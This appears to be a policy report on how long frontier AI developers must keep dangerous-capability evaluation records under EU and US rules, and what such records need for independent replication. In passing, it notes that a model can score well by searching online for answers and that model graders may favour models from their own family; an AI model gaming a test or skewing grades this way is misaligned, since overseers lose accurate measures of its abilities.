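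The word "description" limits what developers must keep. A developer could describe the invented network test at length, including its purpose, number of tasks, token budget and scoring rule, without keeping a runnable copy of the harness. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep the description up to date, but the measure doesn't specify whether they must save the old version when they replace it. If a developer retests a model after further training and overwrites the earlier entry, the evidence behind the original release decision may be lost.

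Signatories must also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report has to give all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must also describe:

- how the developer ran the evaluations and what tasks they contained,
- how it scored them,
- how it elicited the model's abilities, and
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist, and across model versions and settings.

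The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. It may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. After delivery, the Office holds a copy that the developer cannot delete, which none of the state retention rules ensures for test methods.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to catch faults reliably. If a simulated server had crashed in 25 of the 500 attempts of the invented test, five random transcripts would include at least one crash only about 23% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 60 transcripts. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to supply a "sufficiently large number" of further samples if the office asks later. A company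 can do that only if it still has the transcripts, so the rule implies that it should store them, but it sets no time period.

Signatories keep documentation about serious incidents for a separate period of at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. This documentation includes an analysis of the root cause and the model outputs that led to the harm. An old test could be relevant to the analysis, for instance if the developer had tested for the ability that caused the harm, but the rule does not mention test files.

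### What counts as reproducible

Appendix 3 of the code requires signatories to do more than describe their evaluations. They must ensure that the evaluations have internal validity (the result is accurate for the setting tested), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate, reproduce or improve on them.

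In this report's terms, this means replicating the result, which is a stricter standard than the one in the American clause. The code does not define how close the two results must be, so someone has to decide whether 42% and 47% are consistent. In the invented test, that gap is within ordinary sampling error, so it should not count against the developer.

The definition does not list the model among the things that must stay the same. But it would make no sense without a fixed model, and the code states elsewhere that "model" refers to the relevant version, so the "conditions" presumably include the checkpoint. An outside team that tested the released version and got 57% would therefore not have shown that the original evaluation was irreproducible. However, no measure requires a developer to keep the checkpoint it tested. The security commitments even allow for its deletion, since they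 apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

Samwald and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that may show reproducibility, some much stronger than others. A successful reproduction by an independent third party is direct proof, at least for the day it happened. A successful peer review is weaker, because a reviewer can approve a method without running it. A developer may also securely give the AI Office adequate amounts of its evaluation data and code, with documentation of the methods, the test environment and the elicitation techniques. This comes closest to the kind of file that the replicability clause called for. The last kind of evidence is the use of publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools, which makes a test easier to repeat but does not help much if the developer's settings are missing.

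The list is open-ended and joined by "and/or", so a developer could offer only the weakest item. The AI Office would not have to accept that item alone, because the commitment is to ensure reproducibility and the list only gives examples of how to show it.

The full standard applies to the complete risk assessment before release and to any new one that circumstances later require. Signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations, often automated, throughout a model's life. The code exempts these from Appendix 3, so they need not be reproducible, but signatories must still describe them under Measure 10.1.

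The code also does not expressly require an evaluation to stay reproducible. Its two main requirements are that the evaluation be reproducible when the developer conducts it and that the developer keep a description of it for ten years. A developer could therefore pass an independent reproduction in 2027, delete the evaluation software in 2029 and still have an adequate description on file in 2036. One could argue that the code already forbids this, since it is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The code would be stronger if it addressed the case directly.

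### What a signature does

The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The AI Act applies to a company whether or not it signs the code, and signing does not make the code legally binding. A signatory may rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets its duties under the act, while a company that does not sign must show this by other adequate means. Even for a signatory, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the code's statement of objectives. The Commission could therefore find that a company had followed Measure 10.1 and still fallen short of Article 53. A signatory that breaks a measure has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost the easiest way to show that it complied.

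The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider also risks a fine if it ignores a formal request for documents or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

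This last power makes the European file much riskier to neglect than the American ones. In California, a missing file may never be noticed, and the penalty section doesn't cover it anyway. In the European Union, a company that has lost its evaluation records could be fined once the Commission formally requests them, even if no one has been harmed.

### One model, several dates

Suppose an American developer that has signed the European code releases a frontier model in the United States and the EU on 15 March 2027. It publishes a transparency report the same day, with some passages redacted. On 1 January 2028 it publishes a redacted framework under the Illinois act, and it receives its first Illinois audit report later that year. A serious incident occurs in June 2028, and the developer writes its last document about the incident on 1 September 2028. It withdraws the model on 15 February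 2029 and stops using it internally the same day.

| Rule | What the company keeps | Earliest date it may discard it |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, for test files that were never in a published document | Nothing required | At once |
| California SB 53 | Passages blacked out of the transparency report | 15 March 2032 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | The same passages | 15 March 2032 |
| Illinois SB 315, redactions | Passages blacked out of the 2028 framework | 1 January 2033 |
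| Illinois SB 315, audit | Unredacted audit report | 15 February 2034, or later if it still deploys another frontier model |
| EU code, incidents | Documentation of the June 2028 incident | 1 September 2033 |
| EU code, evaluations | Detailed description of evaluations and results | 15 March 2037 |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | The representative's copy of the technical documentation | 15 March 2037 |
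| New York's repealed clause | Test information detailed enough to replicate the procedure | 15 February 2034 |

The dates for redactions assume that the five years run from publication.

The company must keep its file three years longer under the European rules than it would have under the repealed clause, but that difference depends on how soon it withdraws the model. The clause counted from withdrawal and the European period counts from release, so the two would end together for a model that stayed in use for exactly five years. If this company had kept its model in use until March 2035, the clause would have required it to keep the records until March 2040, three years after the European period ended. People are also most likely to want old test records for long-lived models, because there has been more time for something to go wrong.

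The second column matters more than the third. In 2033 the company would have to hold a description of its tests, an audit report and perhaps some incident papers. The repealed clause would also have required it to keep enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No current rule expressly requires keeping that detail for so long.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could override the state rules, but no such law existed at the start of December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion between a Utah legislator, a technology trade group and a privacy group. The legislator was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and the privacy group's director did not expect one to be signed in that time.

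Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes two steps the executive branch has taken to restrain state AI laws without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly pre-empts (overrides) conflicting state AI laws. Neither step repeals a state's retention rule. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but a court would first have to find that some federal law does.

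The most relevant bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. According to Obernolte's office, it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Those requirements would be an obvious place for the Under Secretary to put any federal rule on test records.

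The July version would also have limited the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that section 9(b) would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Illinois duty to keep an audit report would be at risk because it is part of an audit rule. The redaction rules would probably be at risk too, since they belong to transparency laws. It is less clear whether section 9(b) would bar a new replicability clause. A state could argue that a duty to store files privately discloses nothing and so falls outside all three areas. A developer would reply that the files exist to support the risk disclosures.

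In November Trahan released an outline that would turn this ban into a floor, so that state laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal act does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a report that she may advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January. A floor would help a state that wanted to restore the replicability clause, but someone would have to decide whether a record-keeping duty makes a law "more protective" when it doesn't add to a model's safeguards.

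Illinois has also chosen to prepare for a federal law. Its emergency management agency must designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to the state act or stricter, including on audits. A developer that follows a designated rule counts as complying with the state act to that extent, so it might no longer have to follow the state's own retention rules. California and New York have similar provisions, but theirs cover only incident reporting and would not affect the five-year rule.

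### When an investigation is foreseeable

A developer may also have to keep test files that no AI law protects. In American courts, any party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably foresees a lawsuit. Companies usually respond by issuing a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to suspend routine deletion. In a dispute about a model's dangerous capabilities, the hold could cover the harness, the transcripts, internal messages about the results and possibly the checkpoint.

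Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses irreplaceable electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

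The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not weaken this duty, since their requirements add to duties under other law. If the developer in the table foresaw a lawsuit in January 2032, it could not destroy the relevant passages that March just because its five-year retention period had ended.

But the duty covers only what still exists when it begins. Suppose the same developer deleted its harness in 2028 under an ordinary storage policy, when it had no reason to expect a claim, and somebody used the model in an attack a year later. The developer would then have to preserve everything it had left, but deleting the harness would not have breached the duty.

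## Why make developers keep test records for years?

A retention rule applies even when no lawsuit is expected, unlike the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. Some people who later want the file will want to run the test again, so they need enough detail to replicate it. Others only want to know what the developer did and found, and for them it is enough to have a complete file that the developer made at the time and has not altered since.

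American regulators dealt with a similar problem in chemicals and engines long before AI, and the chemical rules began with a fraud.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the laboratory rules

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), based near Chicago, tested chemicals on animals for manufacturers, who sent the results to regulators as evidence of safety. The Amicus Journal (1983) reported that IBT produced 22,000 toxicology studies over a quarter of a century.

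In 1976 Adrian Gross, an investigator at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought one of these studies looked unrealistic, so he read its raw data. He kept finding the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which meant that an animal's body had decomposed too badly to examine. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at the laboratory, later testified that his superior had invented body weights to fill gaps in a report. Someone who read only the finished reports would have had little chance of noticing any of this. In June 1977 the laboratory shredded some of its documents, and its president called the shredding an accident.

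In the 1970s, FDA inspectors found that some safety studies fell short of acceptable practice, and the agency responded with "good laboratory practice" rules, which govern how a laboratory runs, documents and stores a study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its own version after learning of the allegations against IBT. EPA (1983) acknowledged in a press release that it had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data and that many of them then needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983, a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

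The eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, sets out EPA's rules for industrial chemicals in *Reporting of study results*. A laboratory must keep a study's raw data, protocols, final report, most specimens, and correspondence about how to interpret the data. It must index the archive and name a person responsible for it. To change a final report, the study director must sign an amendment that identifies the change and gives the reason. If the laboratory goes out of business, its files pass to the company that sponsored the study.

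Under section 792.195, when EPA requires a test by rule, the laboratory must keep the material for at least ten years after the rule takes effect. When EPA and a company negotiate the testing instead, the ten years run from the publication of their agreement. For studies submitted under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which deals mainly with new chemicals, the period is five years from submission. The laboratory may discard fragile specimens sooner, once their quality no longer "affords evaluation".

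None of these periods depends on when the chemical leaves the market. The laboratory rules are therefore a good precedent for making companies keep raw records, but not for the replicability clause's formula of availability plus five years. The case for that formula has to rest on how people would use the records.

### Checking a safety claim

A developer that cites a low score as a reason to release a model has a commercial interest in that score, and outsiders cannot see how the developer got it. If the developer has to keep a record of the test, someone can check the score later, and the developer knows this when it runs the test.

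Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that California's SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify that developers keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes the final report of Newsom's working group, which used the history of tobacco to argue that independent verification is necessary because companies can mislead the public even when good evidence exists.

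In the IBT case, Gross found the problem by reading the archive, without having to repeat a long study on rats. But reading could only discredit the evidence, so someone had to test the pesticides again to learn whether they were safe. Similarly, in the invented network test, an honest archive of transcripts full of server crashes would let an auditor reject the 42% score. To find the correct score, the auditor would have to rerun the test, which requires records detailed enough to replicate it.

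People may still rely on claims about a model after it is withdrawn. A developer might argue that its new model is safe because it is barely more capable than the last one, which passed its tests. If the developer published the old model's weights, people may still be running it. A rule that ended retention on the day of withdrawal would also let a developer that expected awkward questions, but not yet a lawsuit, avoid answering by withdrawing the model and deleting its test records. For a closed model with no close successor, though, the value of checking old claims probably fades quickly.

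### Finding the results a developer left out

A developer can mislead people without falsifying anything, by running a test several times and publishing only the most favorable result. Suppose the model in the invented test has a true success rate of 52%, above the company's 50% threshold. If the 500 attempts are independent, about one run in six will still score below 50%. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes the lowest score, that score will be below 50% about 60% of the time.

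To expose this, it matters more that the records cover every run than that they describe each one in detail. An outsider who repeated the published run from a perfect record would probably get a slightly higher score and put the difference down to chance. Records of the other four runs would expose it, even if they were too thin for anyone to repeat those runs.

US rules for heavy-duty engines address the problem directly. Manufacturers test engines in vehicles that customers already own, and must keep the records for five years after they finish all the testing required for an engine family. J. J. Keller (2023), a compliance publisher, reproduces the rule, section 1036.435, as EPA adopted it in January 2023. Besides the official reports and the relevant calibration results, manufacturers must keep records of:

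- how they recruited, screened and selected the vehicles,
- what maintenance and adjustments they made to the engine before the test,
- the results of all void, incomplete and voluntary tests, and
- their efforts to work out why an engine failed a standard.

Each item makes a particular trick harder to hide. A manufacturer could otherwise pick well-kept trucks, tune the engines beforehand, or discard a bad run by declaring it void. An AI developer could also leave out easy tasks, alter the harness between runs, or blame a high score on a software fault. The replicability clause would have failed to cover much of this, because it applied only to the tests that a developer used in its assessment.

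Outsiders cannot easily tell how often AI developers discard test runs with unwelcome results. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. A California Assembly committee analysis opens with that passage. The passage describes a motive for selective reporting but is not evidence that it happens.

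One omitted test run may be an honest mistake, but a pattern of omissions would show up only across several models. To check for one, an investigator would need records of tests on models that the company had already withdrawn.

### Working out after a harm what the developer knew

Somebody might get help from a model in 2028 with an attack they carry out in 2030, a year after the developer withdrew the model. A court would then ask what the developer knew when it released the model and whether it took reasonable care. SB 1047 would have made the quality of the developer's documentation relevant to that question. The June 2024 draft would also have had a state body propose jury instructions, taking into account whether the developer had "carefully and rigorously investigated, documented, and accurately measured" the risks.

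An earlier draft of the bill made the timing of the developer's knowledge especially important. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), explains that a developer could not rely on a finding of safety that ignored foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised testing body, had identified it by the time of release. A court could hardly apply that rule without knowing which test the developer ran, when it ran the test, and what its staff thought of the result.

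This mainly requires an honest archive with reliable dates. Enough detail to replicate the test would help an expert witness judge whether it could have detected the ability that caused the harm, but nobody has to rerun a test to show that a manager read the result before release. The laboratory rules suit this purpose well because they cover correspondence about how to interpret results, where doubts about a study are likely to appear.

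The IBT prosecution is good evidence that such files matter. The trial judge in *United States v. Keplinger*, Nordberg (1983), said the case necessarily involved a large amount of documentary circumstantial evidence. The trial took six months and produced more than 17,000 pages of transcript, according to Cudahy, a judge who heard the appeal. The indictment covered conduct between 1970 and 1977, and the trial began in 1983. If everyone involved had destroyed their papers after five years, prosecutors could have lost much of the early evidence before they brought charges.

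A company that expects a court to read its file may write a flattering one. This is a reason to require the transcripts and messages as well as the final write-up, since thousands of pages of raw material are much harder to falsify consistently. The file can also protect a careful developer whose staff have left or forgotten why they made a decision.

### Comparing models and re-examining old results

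Suppose a developer's 2027 model scores 42% on the invented test, and its 2029 model scores 57% with a much better harness. The 15-point gain could come from the model, the harness or both. To measure the two effects separately, the developer has to run the new model with the old harness, tasks and token limit. AISI keeps a simple harness and a small token budget for some of its cyber tasks for this reason.

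Comparing models over time therefore requires records detailed enough for others to repeat the old test. Old transcripts might suggest why the first model failed, but they aren't enough to run the same test on a new model. Timing is also a reason to keep the records after a model is withdrawn, because a company often withdraws a model when its successor is ready, which is when the comparison becomes interesting. However, an old test no longer measures progress once every new model completes every task or the tasks have leaked into training data.

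Re-examining an old result doesn't always require rerunning the test. The Amicus Journal describes a large audit of IBT's studies, in which pathologists from the FDA, EPA, Canada and Sweden had been looking for bad science and fraud since late 1979. Stored material is just as useful when a method improves. Suppose a better grading program found that 45 of the 290 failed attempts in the invented test had actually succeeded by a route the old program didn't detect. The score would rise from 42% to 51% and cross the company's threshold, without anyone running the model again.

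Reviewers can use archived transcripts to correct grading mistakes, but not to find out what the model could have done with better elicitation. If the original testers gave the model poor tools, the transcripts record only what it did with those tools. Retesting it with better tools requires the old checkpoint and enough of the harness to build on.

This purpose alone would justify keeping every record forever, because methods may keep improving for decades. Any limit has to come from the cost of storage and the declining interest in old models, and neither is a reason to choose exactly five years.

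### Where the comparison with laboratories fails

AI developers resemble chemical and engine manufacturers in ways that matter for record-keeping. The company selling the product produces or pays for the evidence, a regulator can rarely repeat all the tests, and a finished report can leave out whatever went wrong.

The comparison is much weaker for test methods. Engine manufacturers keep their calibration results under part 1065 of the federal regulations, a measurement procedure they all share, so their records can refer to the procedure instead of describing it. AI developers share far fewer procedures, and even the NAAIMES guidance leaves out agent tests and red-teaming. An AI record therefore has to describe much of the method itself, so the detail needed for replication matters more than it does for an engine.

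A rule that developers keep "void" tests would also be hard to copy, because it assumes that people agree on what a valid test is. In the invented test, suppose 80 of the model's 290 failed attempts were refusals. If the developer counts refusals as failures, the score is 210 out of 500, or 42%. If it treats them as void, the score is 210 out of 420, or 50%, which meets the threshold for extra safeguards. There are arguments for both choices. Until testers agree on one, a rule would have to make the developer keep every attempt and explain each exclusion.

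The exception for perishable specimens, such as blood samples, does not carry over well to test records either. Transcripts do not deteriorate. A harness may stop running as other software changes, but a programmer can still read its code and perhaps rebuild it, so a developer would have little excuse for discarding it.

AI test records also differ in who holds them. IBT was a contractor, and the laboratory rules require both the laboratory and the sponsor to keep the final report. An AI developer that tests its own model may hold the only copy of all its test records. The replicability clause had no equivalent of the rule that transfers a closed laboratory's files to its sponsor, so the records could have been lost if a developer went bankrupt.

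A chemical may stay in use for decades, but a developer may replace a closed model within a year or two. This weakens the case for keeping AI test records for a very long time, except when the model's weights are public.

### What opponents argued

The best-documented objections come from the debate over SB 1047. Trade groups objected to the bill as a whole, so their objections apply to record-keeping only indirectly.

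A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill would burden developers "without commensurate gains in safety". Senator Wiener replied, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, that the duties applied only to a handful of companies whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that the duties followed practices leading developers had already adopted. The Assembly committee, in its later analysis, also denied that the requirements were onerous. Neither side estimated the cost of record-keeping.

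As a rough estimate, if each of the 500 attempts used 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its simulated network, the transcripts would contain 50 billion tokens, or about 200 gigabytes of text. Storing them would cost about $50 a year at two cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for cloud storage. Staff time and security for files that could help someone build a weapon would each cost far more. But these costs still look small compared with $100 million for training, so the reply to the objection is convincing for SB 1047. It doesn't work for a bill with no size threshold, and Minnesota's appears to have none.

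The complaint about vague wording has better support. The Chamber's coalition called the requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The Senate committee partly agreed, describing the language on developers' obligations as "arguably overly vague" and worrying that so many of the bill's standards depended on what was reasonable. Wiener defended the wording by arguing that nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines, because the field would keep changing.

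This objection also applies to the replicability clause, since "sufficient detail" depends on who the third party is. A partial remedy could be to list what a record must contain, as the laboratory rules do for final reports. Their list has 14 items, including the statistical methods, the test system and any circumstances that may have affected the quality of the data. A similar list for AI would go out of date sooner, so lawmakers would do better to let a regulator maintain it than to write it into a statute.

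The coalition objected that developers would face harsh penalties for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse of their models. This objection is about who should be liable for an attack, and it would apply even if the bill had no rule on records. A more specific worry is that records become evidence in lawsuits, so testers will avoid recording bad results or looking for them. The coalition's quoted objections do not include this argument, but it follows fairly naturally from their concern about lawsuits.

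Test records can be used in court against those who keep them, as the IBT defendants discovered. The IBT case doesn't show whether this makes testing less candid. Any such effect would probably be weakest for tests that the law requires, because a developer can't skip them and a poor record would count against it in court. It would probably be strongest for optional tests, such as those an employee runs out of curiosity. The engine rules create the same tension by making manufacturers keep the results of voluntary tests. A legislature could reduce this tension by limiting how claimants may use exploratory results in court, although this would also deprive injured people of some evidence.

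The last objection is that paperwork gives false assurance. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, raises this objection to good laboratory practice in written comments to the European Food Safety Authority. It argues that governments should have responded to fraud by creating independent testing, but instead imposed a quality-management system that does not guarantee the scientific quality of a study. A laboratory can keep immaculate records of an experiment too small to detect any harm, and an AI developer could keep equally good records of a test in which the model had hardly any tools.

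ENSSER also cites a later fraud at another American company, Craven Laboratories, in the 1990s. EPA's laboratory standards had been in place for several years by then, so they evidently did not end fraud in the industry, though we can't infer from one case how many frauds they prevented. The argument about scientific quality does not depend on this case, because it follows from what the rules cover.

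The best reply is that records let critics see that a test was poor, but only if a competent critic gets to read them. Environmental Law Reporter (1982) recounts that environmental groups and labour unions responded to the IBT scandal by demanding independent, non-governmental review of pesticide data, and that calls to release the data grew stronger as the scandal emerged. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, similarly urged California to add AI audits by the state or by certified third parties, arguing that large companies should not evaluate their own work.

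## What must a record contain for a stranger to repeat the test?

Even a competent critic can only check what the developer wrote down. To see what "sufficient detail" means in practice, suppose a professional evaluation team receives the developer's file on the invented network test, which has 50 tasks, ten attempts at each, and now a limit of two million tokens per attempt. Nobody who ran the test still works for the developer, so the team can't ask questions.

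### The model

The record has to identify the exact checkpoint tested. A product name isn't enough, because a developer may test many checkpoints under one name. The safest identifier is a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If a team repeating the test computes the same hash from the weights it receives, it has the model that the developer tested. Without the hash, if the team scores 57% where the developer got 42%, the difference might only be due to someone copying the wrong weights.

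Many evaluators reach the model over the internet, so they have no weights to hash. Their record needs to name the company that ran the model and include whatever they know about how the model was set up. *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may accept less text per request or store the weights at lower precision.

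The team also needs to know which safeguards were on. Testers sometimes switch them off to imitate an attacker who has bypassed them. If the record doesn't mention this, the team may test the protected model, see it refuse, and wrongly conclude that the developer overestimated its abilities. The team can't correct for this by assuming that safeguards always lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also does some damage to the model.

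The system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the task) and the sampling settings belong in the same part of the file. One of these settings, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. Many newer models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. A team that guesses these values is running its own variant of the test. Even the right values don't guarantee identical output. NAAIMES notes that answers vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider groups requests. The team should therefore expect a similar score, but different transcripts.

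### The harness, the network and the tasks

The developer should keep the harness as code, because a description such as "the model could run commands and read the output" leaves out too much detail. The harness might cut off output after 10,000 characters, or summarise earlier steps when the conversation gets too long, and a programmer with only the description would have to guess at both. Programmers also keep editing a harness after a test, so the record needs the commit hash, which identifies the exact version tested.

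The model attacks a simulated network, so a team repeating the test needs an image of that network, which is a snapshot of the machines with their operating systems, programs and files. A written list of the machines is a poor substitute. If the way into a server depends on a flaw in one version of its software, a team rebuilding the network from a list could install the repaired version and make the task impossible.

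The list of tools has to show whether the model had internet access. NAAIMES lists searching for the answers online as one way a model can score well without solving a task. If the developer's model could go online and the team's can't, the team's score may be lower only because its model couldn't look up the answers.

The record must contain the full tasks, including their starting files and success conditions. A developer may have good reasons not to publish them, but it can still keep them. Without them, the team would have to write 50 tasks of its own, and could then learn little about the original test from getting a different score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), allows for this weaker kind of check by asking evaluators to share enough for others to replicate, where feasible, either the evaluation itself or "the methods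 it employs".

### Effort and limits

Before the final run, testers usually adjust the prompts and the harness by trial and error to improve the model's performance. NAAIMES asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they discarded. If the record contains only the final harness, a team repeating the test can't tell whether the original testers tried thirty versions or stopped after an afternoon, and could replicate a weak effort without knowing it.

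The testers should also record which tasks they used while tuning. If they adjust the harness on all 50 tasks, it may fit the quirks of those tasks, and the score would then overstate performance on other tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests exploring on two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the set and saving 20–30% for the final run.

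For the invented test, that could mean 3, 35 and 12 tasks. The final score would then come from 120 attempts, and its standard error would rise from 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points, on the same coin-toss assumption as before. A developer with so few tasks might reasonably choose a different split. But if it doesn't record the split, the team can't rule out that the developer tuned the harness on the same tasks it reports.

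Token and time limits take little effort to record but are easily left out. Mythos Preview's score on AISI's network, for example, can't be interpreted without the token limit. A time limit is harder to copy than a token limit because a model on slower computers completes fewer steps in the same time. It would help if the developer also logged the duration and token use of each attempt.

### Grading and comparison with people

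A program decides whether each attempt in the invented test succeeded, so the team needs that program. For long written answers, such as a laboratory protocol, testers often use a language model as the grader and give it a rubric (a written marking scheme). The record must include the rubric, the grading prompt and the exact version of the grading model, because an updated grader may mark the same answer differently. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably. Replacing a missing grader with another could therefore change which model looks stronger.

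Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts. If they don't record who the experts were and what they had to do, another team can repeat the model's part of the comparison but not the experts'. Reed and colleagues had this kind of problem when they added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had taken the harder multiple-answer format and the model the easier one, so a reader who saw only the two scores would have overrated the model. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch beneath their chart.

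### Transcripts, dropped runs and the calculation

A team repeating the test needs the original transcripts only if its score differs and it has to look for the cause. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs of the test and, if a model did the grading, of the grader too.

A large archive also needs labels. NAAIMES recommends tagging each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. If the developer had left 3,000 untagged attempts on file, the team would have to guess which 500 produced the 42%, and the developer could later point to whichever 500 suited it. If the developer left any attempts out of the score, such as refusals it treated as void, the file should also give the reason for each.

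Even with every attempt on file, the score depends on how it is calculated. The 42% is the share of attempts that succeeded. A developer could instead count a task as solved if any of its ten attempts succeeded, which would suit a threat where the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the model always solved 21 tasks and never solved the other 29, both methods would give 42%. But if it had a 42% chance of success on every attempt at every task, the second method would give more than 99%.

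Error bars also depend on the method used to calculate them. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to results from 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks. GLMMs can separate differences between questions from other variation, and NIST found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The team repeating the test therefore needs the developer's formula or, better, the analysis code.

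An analysis plan is more convincing if the developer wrote it before seeing the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, had a plan that specified which studies to include and how to treat missing values, and the paper lists its deviations from that plan. The plan was time-stamped before the paper's release. For a test that affects a decision to release a model, the time stamp would have to be earlier than the first result, or the developer could choose the formula after seeing the score.

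### What the published standards ask for

STREAM and the NAAIMES guidance cover much of this list. STREAM is for a developer's public report. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum. The NAAIMES guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, so it deals mainly with their own working records.

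| Part of the record | STREAM | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Version tested, and whether it matches the released one | Model version and provider |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and any attempts to bypass them | On or off and why, with any bypass attempts and their effects |
| Prompts, settings and limits | Outline of the prompts; sampling settings and limits for full credit | All relevant settings, including prompt templates |
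| Harness and environment | A description, or just a name if the software is open-source | Commit hash of the test code; details of agent set-ups out of scope |
| Tasks | Number, format and one example | Version of the test, and how the evaluator split the tasks |
| Elicitation | Methods used, in detail for full credit | Every setting tried or discarded, with reasons |
| Grader | Rubric, grading model and whether anyone checked it | Scoring configuration, and a check against human judgement |
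| Human baseline | Who took part, how the tester recruited them, and their scores | Worth considering, depending on the purpose |
| Transcripts | No | Full logs, tagged by type of run |
| Calculation | Summary statistics, error and number of runs | Metric, error and method of combining attempts |

A developer that followed both standards would still have gaps in its records. Neither calls for a hash of the weights or an image of the test environment, or specifies how long to keep records. STREAM grades only how well a report describes a test, so a report can get full marks even if the test was badly designed. McCaslin and colleagues chose this approach because a full description lets readers see the flaws for themselves.

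STREAM is too lenient about open-source harnesses. A developer can meet the requirement by naming one, such as an agent framework that comes with Inspect, AISI's test software. A stranger would also need the version number, because open-source software changes. For example, Inspect's default log format changed in version 0.3.46, according to AISI's *Log Files*.

Inspect's main advantage is that it writes a log during the test, so nobody has to remember to make one. Each log has a header and a set of samples, which are the individual attempts. AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that reads only the headers, which helps when the logs are very large. An archivist who kept only the headers would lose the transcripts. Automatic logs can record only what passes through the software, so they can't record why the testers abandoned a harness or whether a provider changed the model behind the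 same name.

The American guidance is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The NAAIMES guidance builds on AI 800-2 and still linked to that draft in July. AI 800-2 covers choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES refers readers to it for more about sampling settings, scoring and version control.

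AI 800-2 is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, so it would not help much with a human trial. NIST expects to issue guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. Agents are a difficult area even within AI 800-2's scope, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) provides research on how reliable they are.

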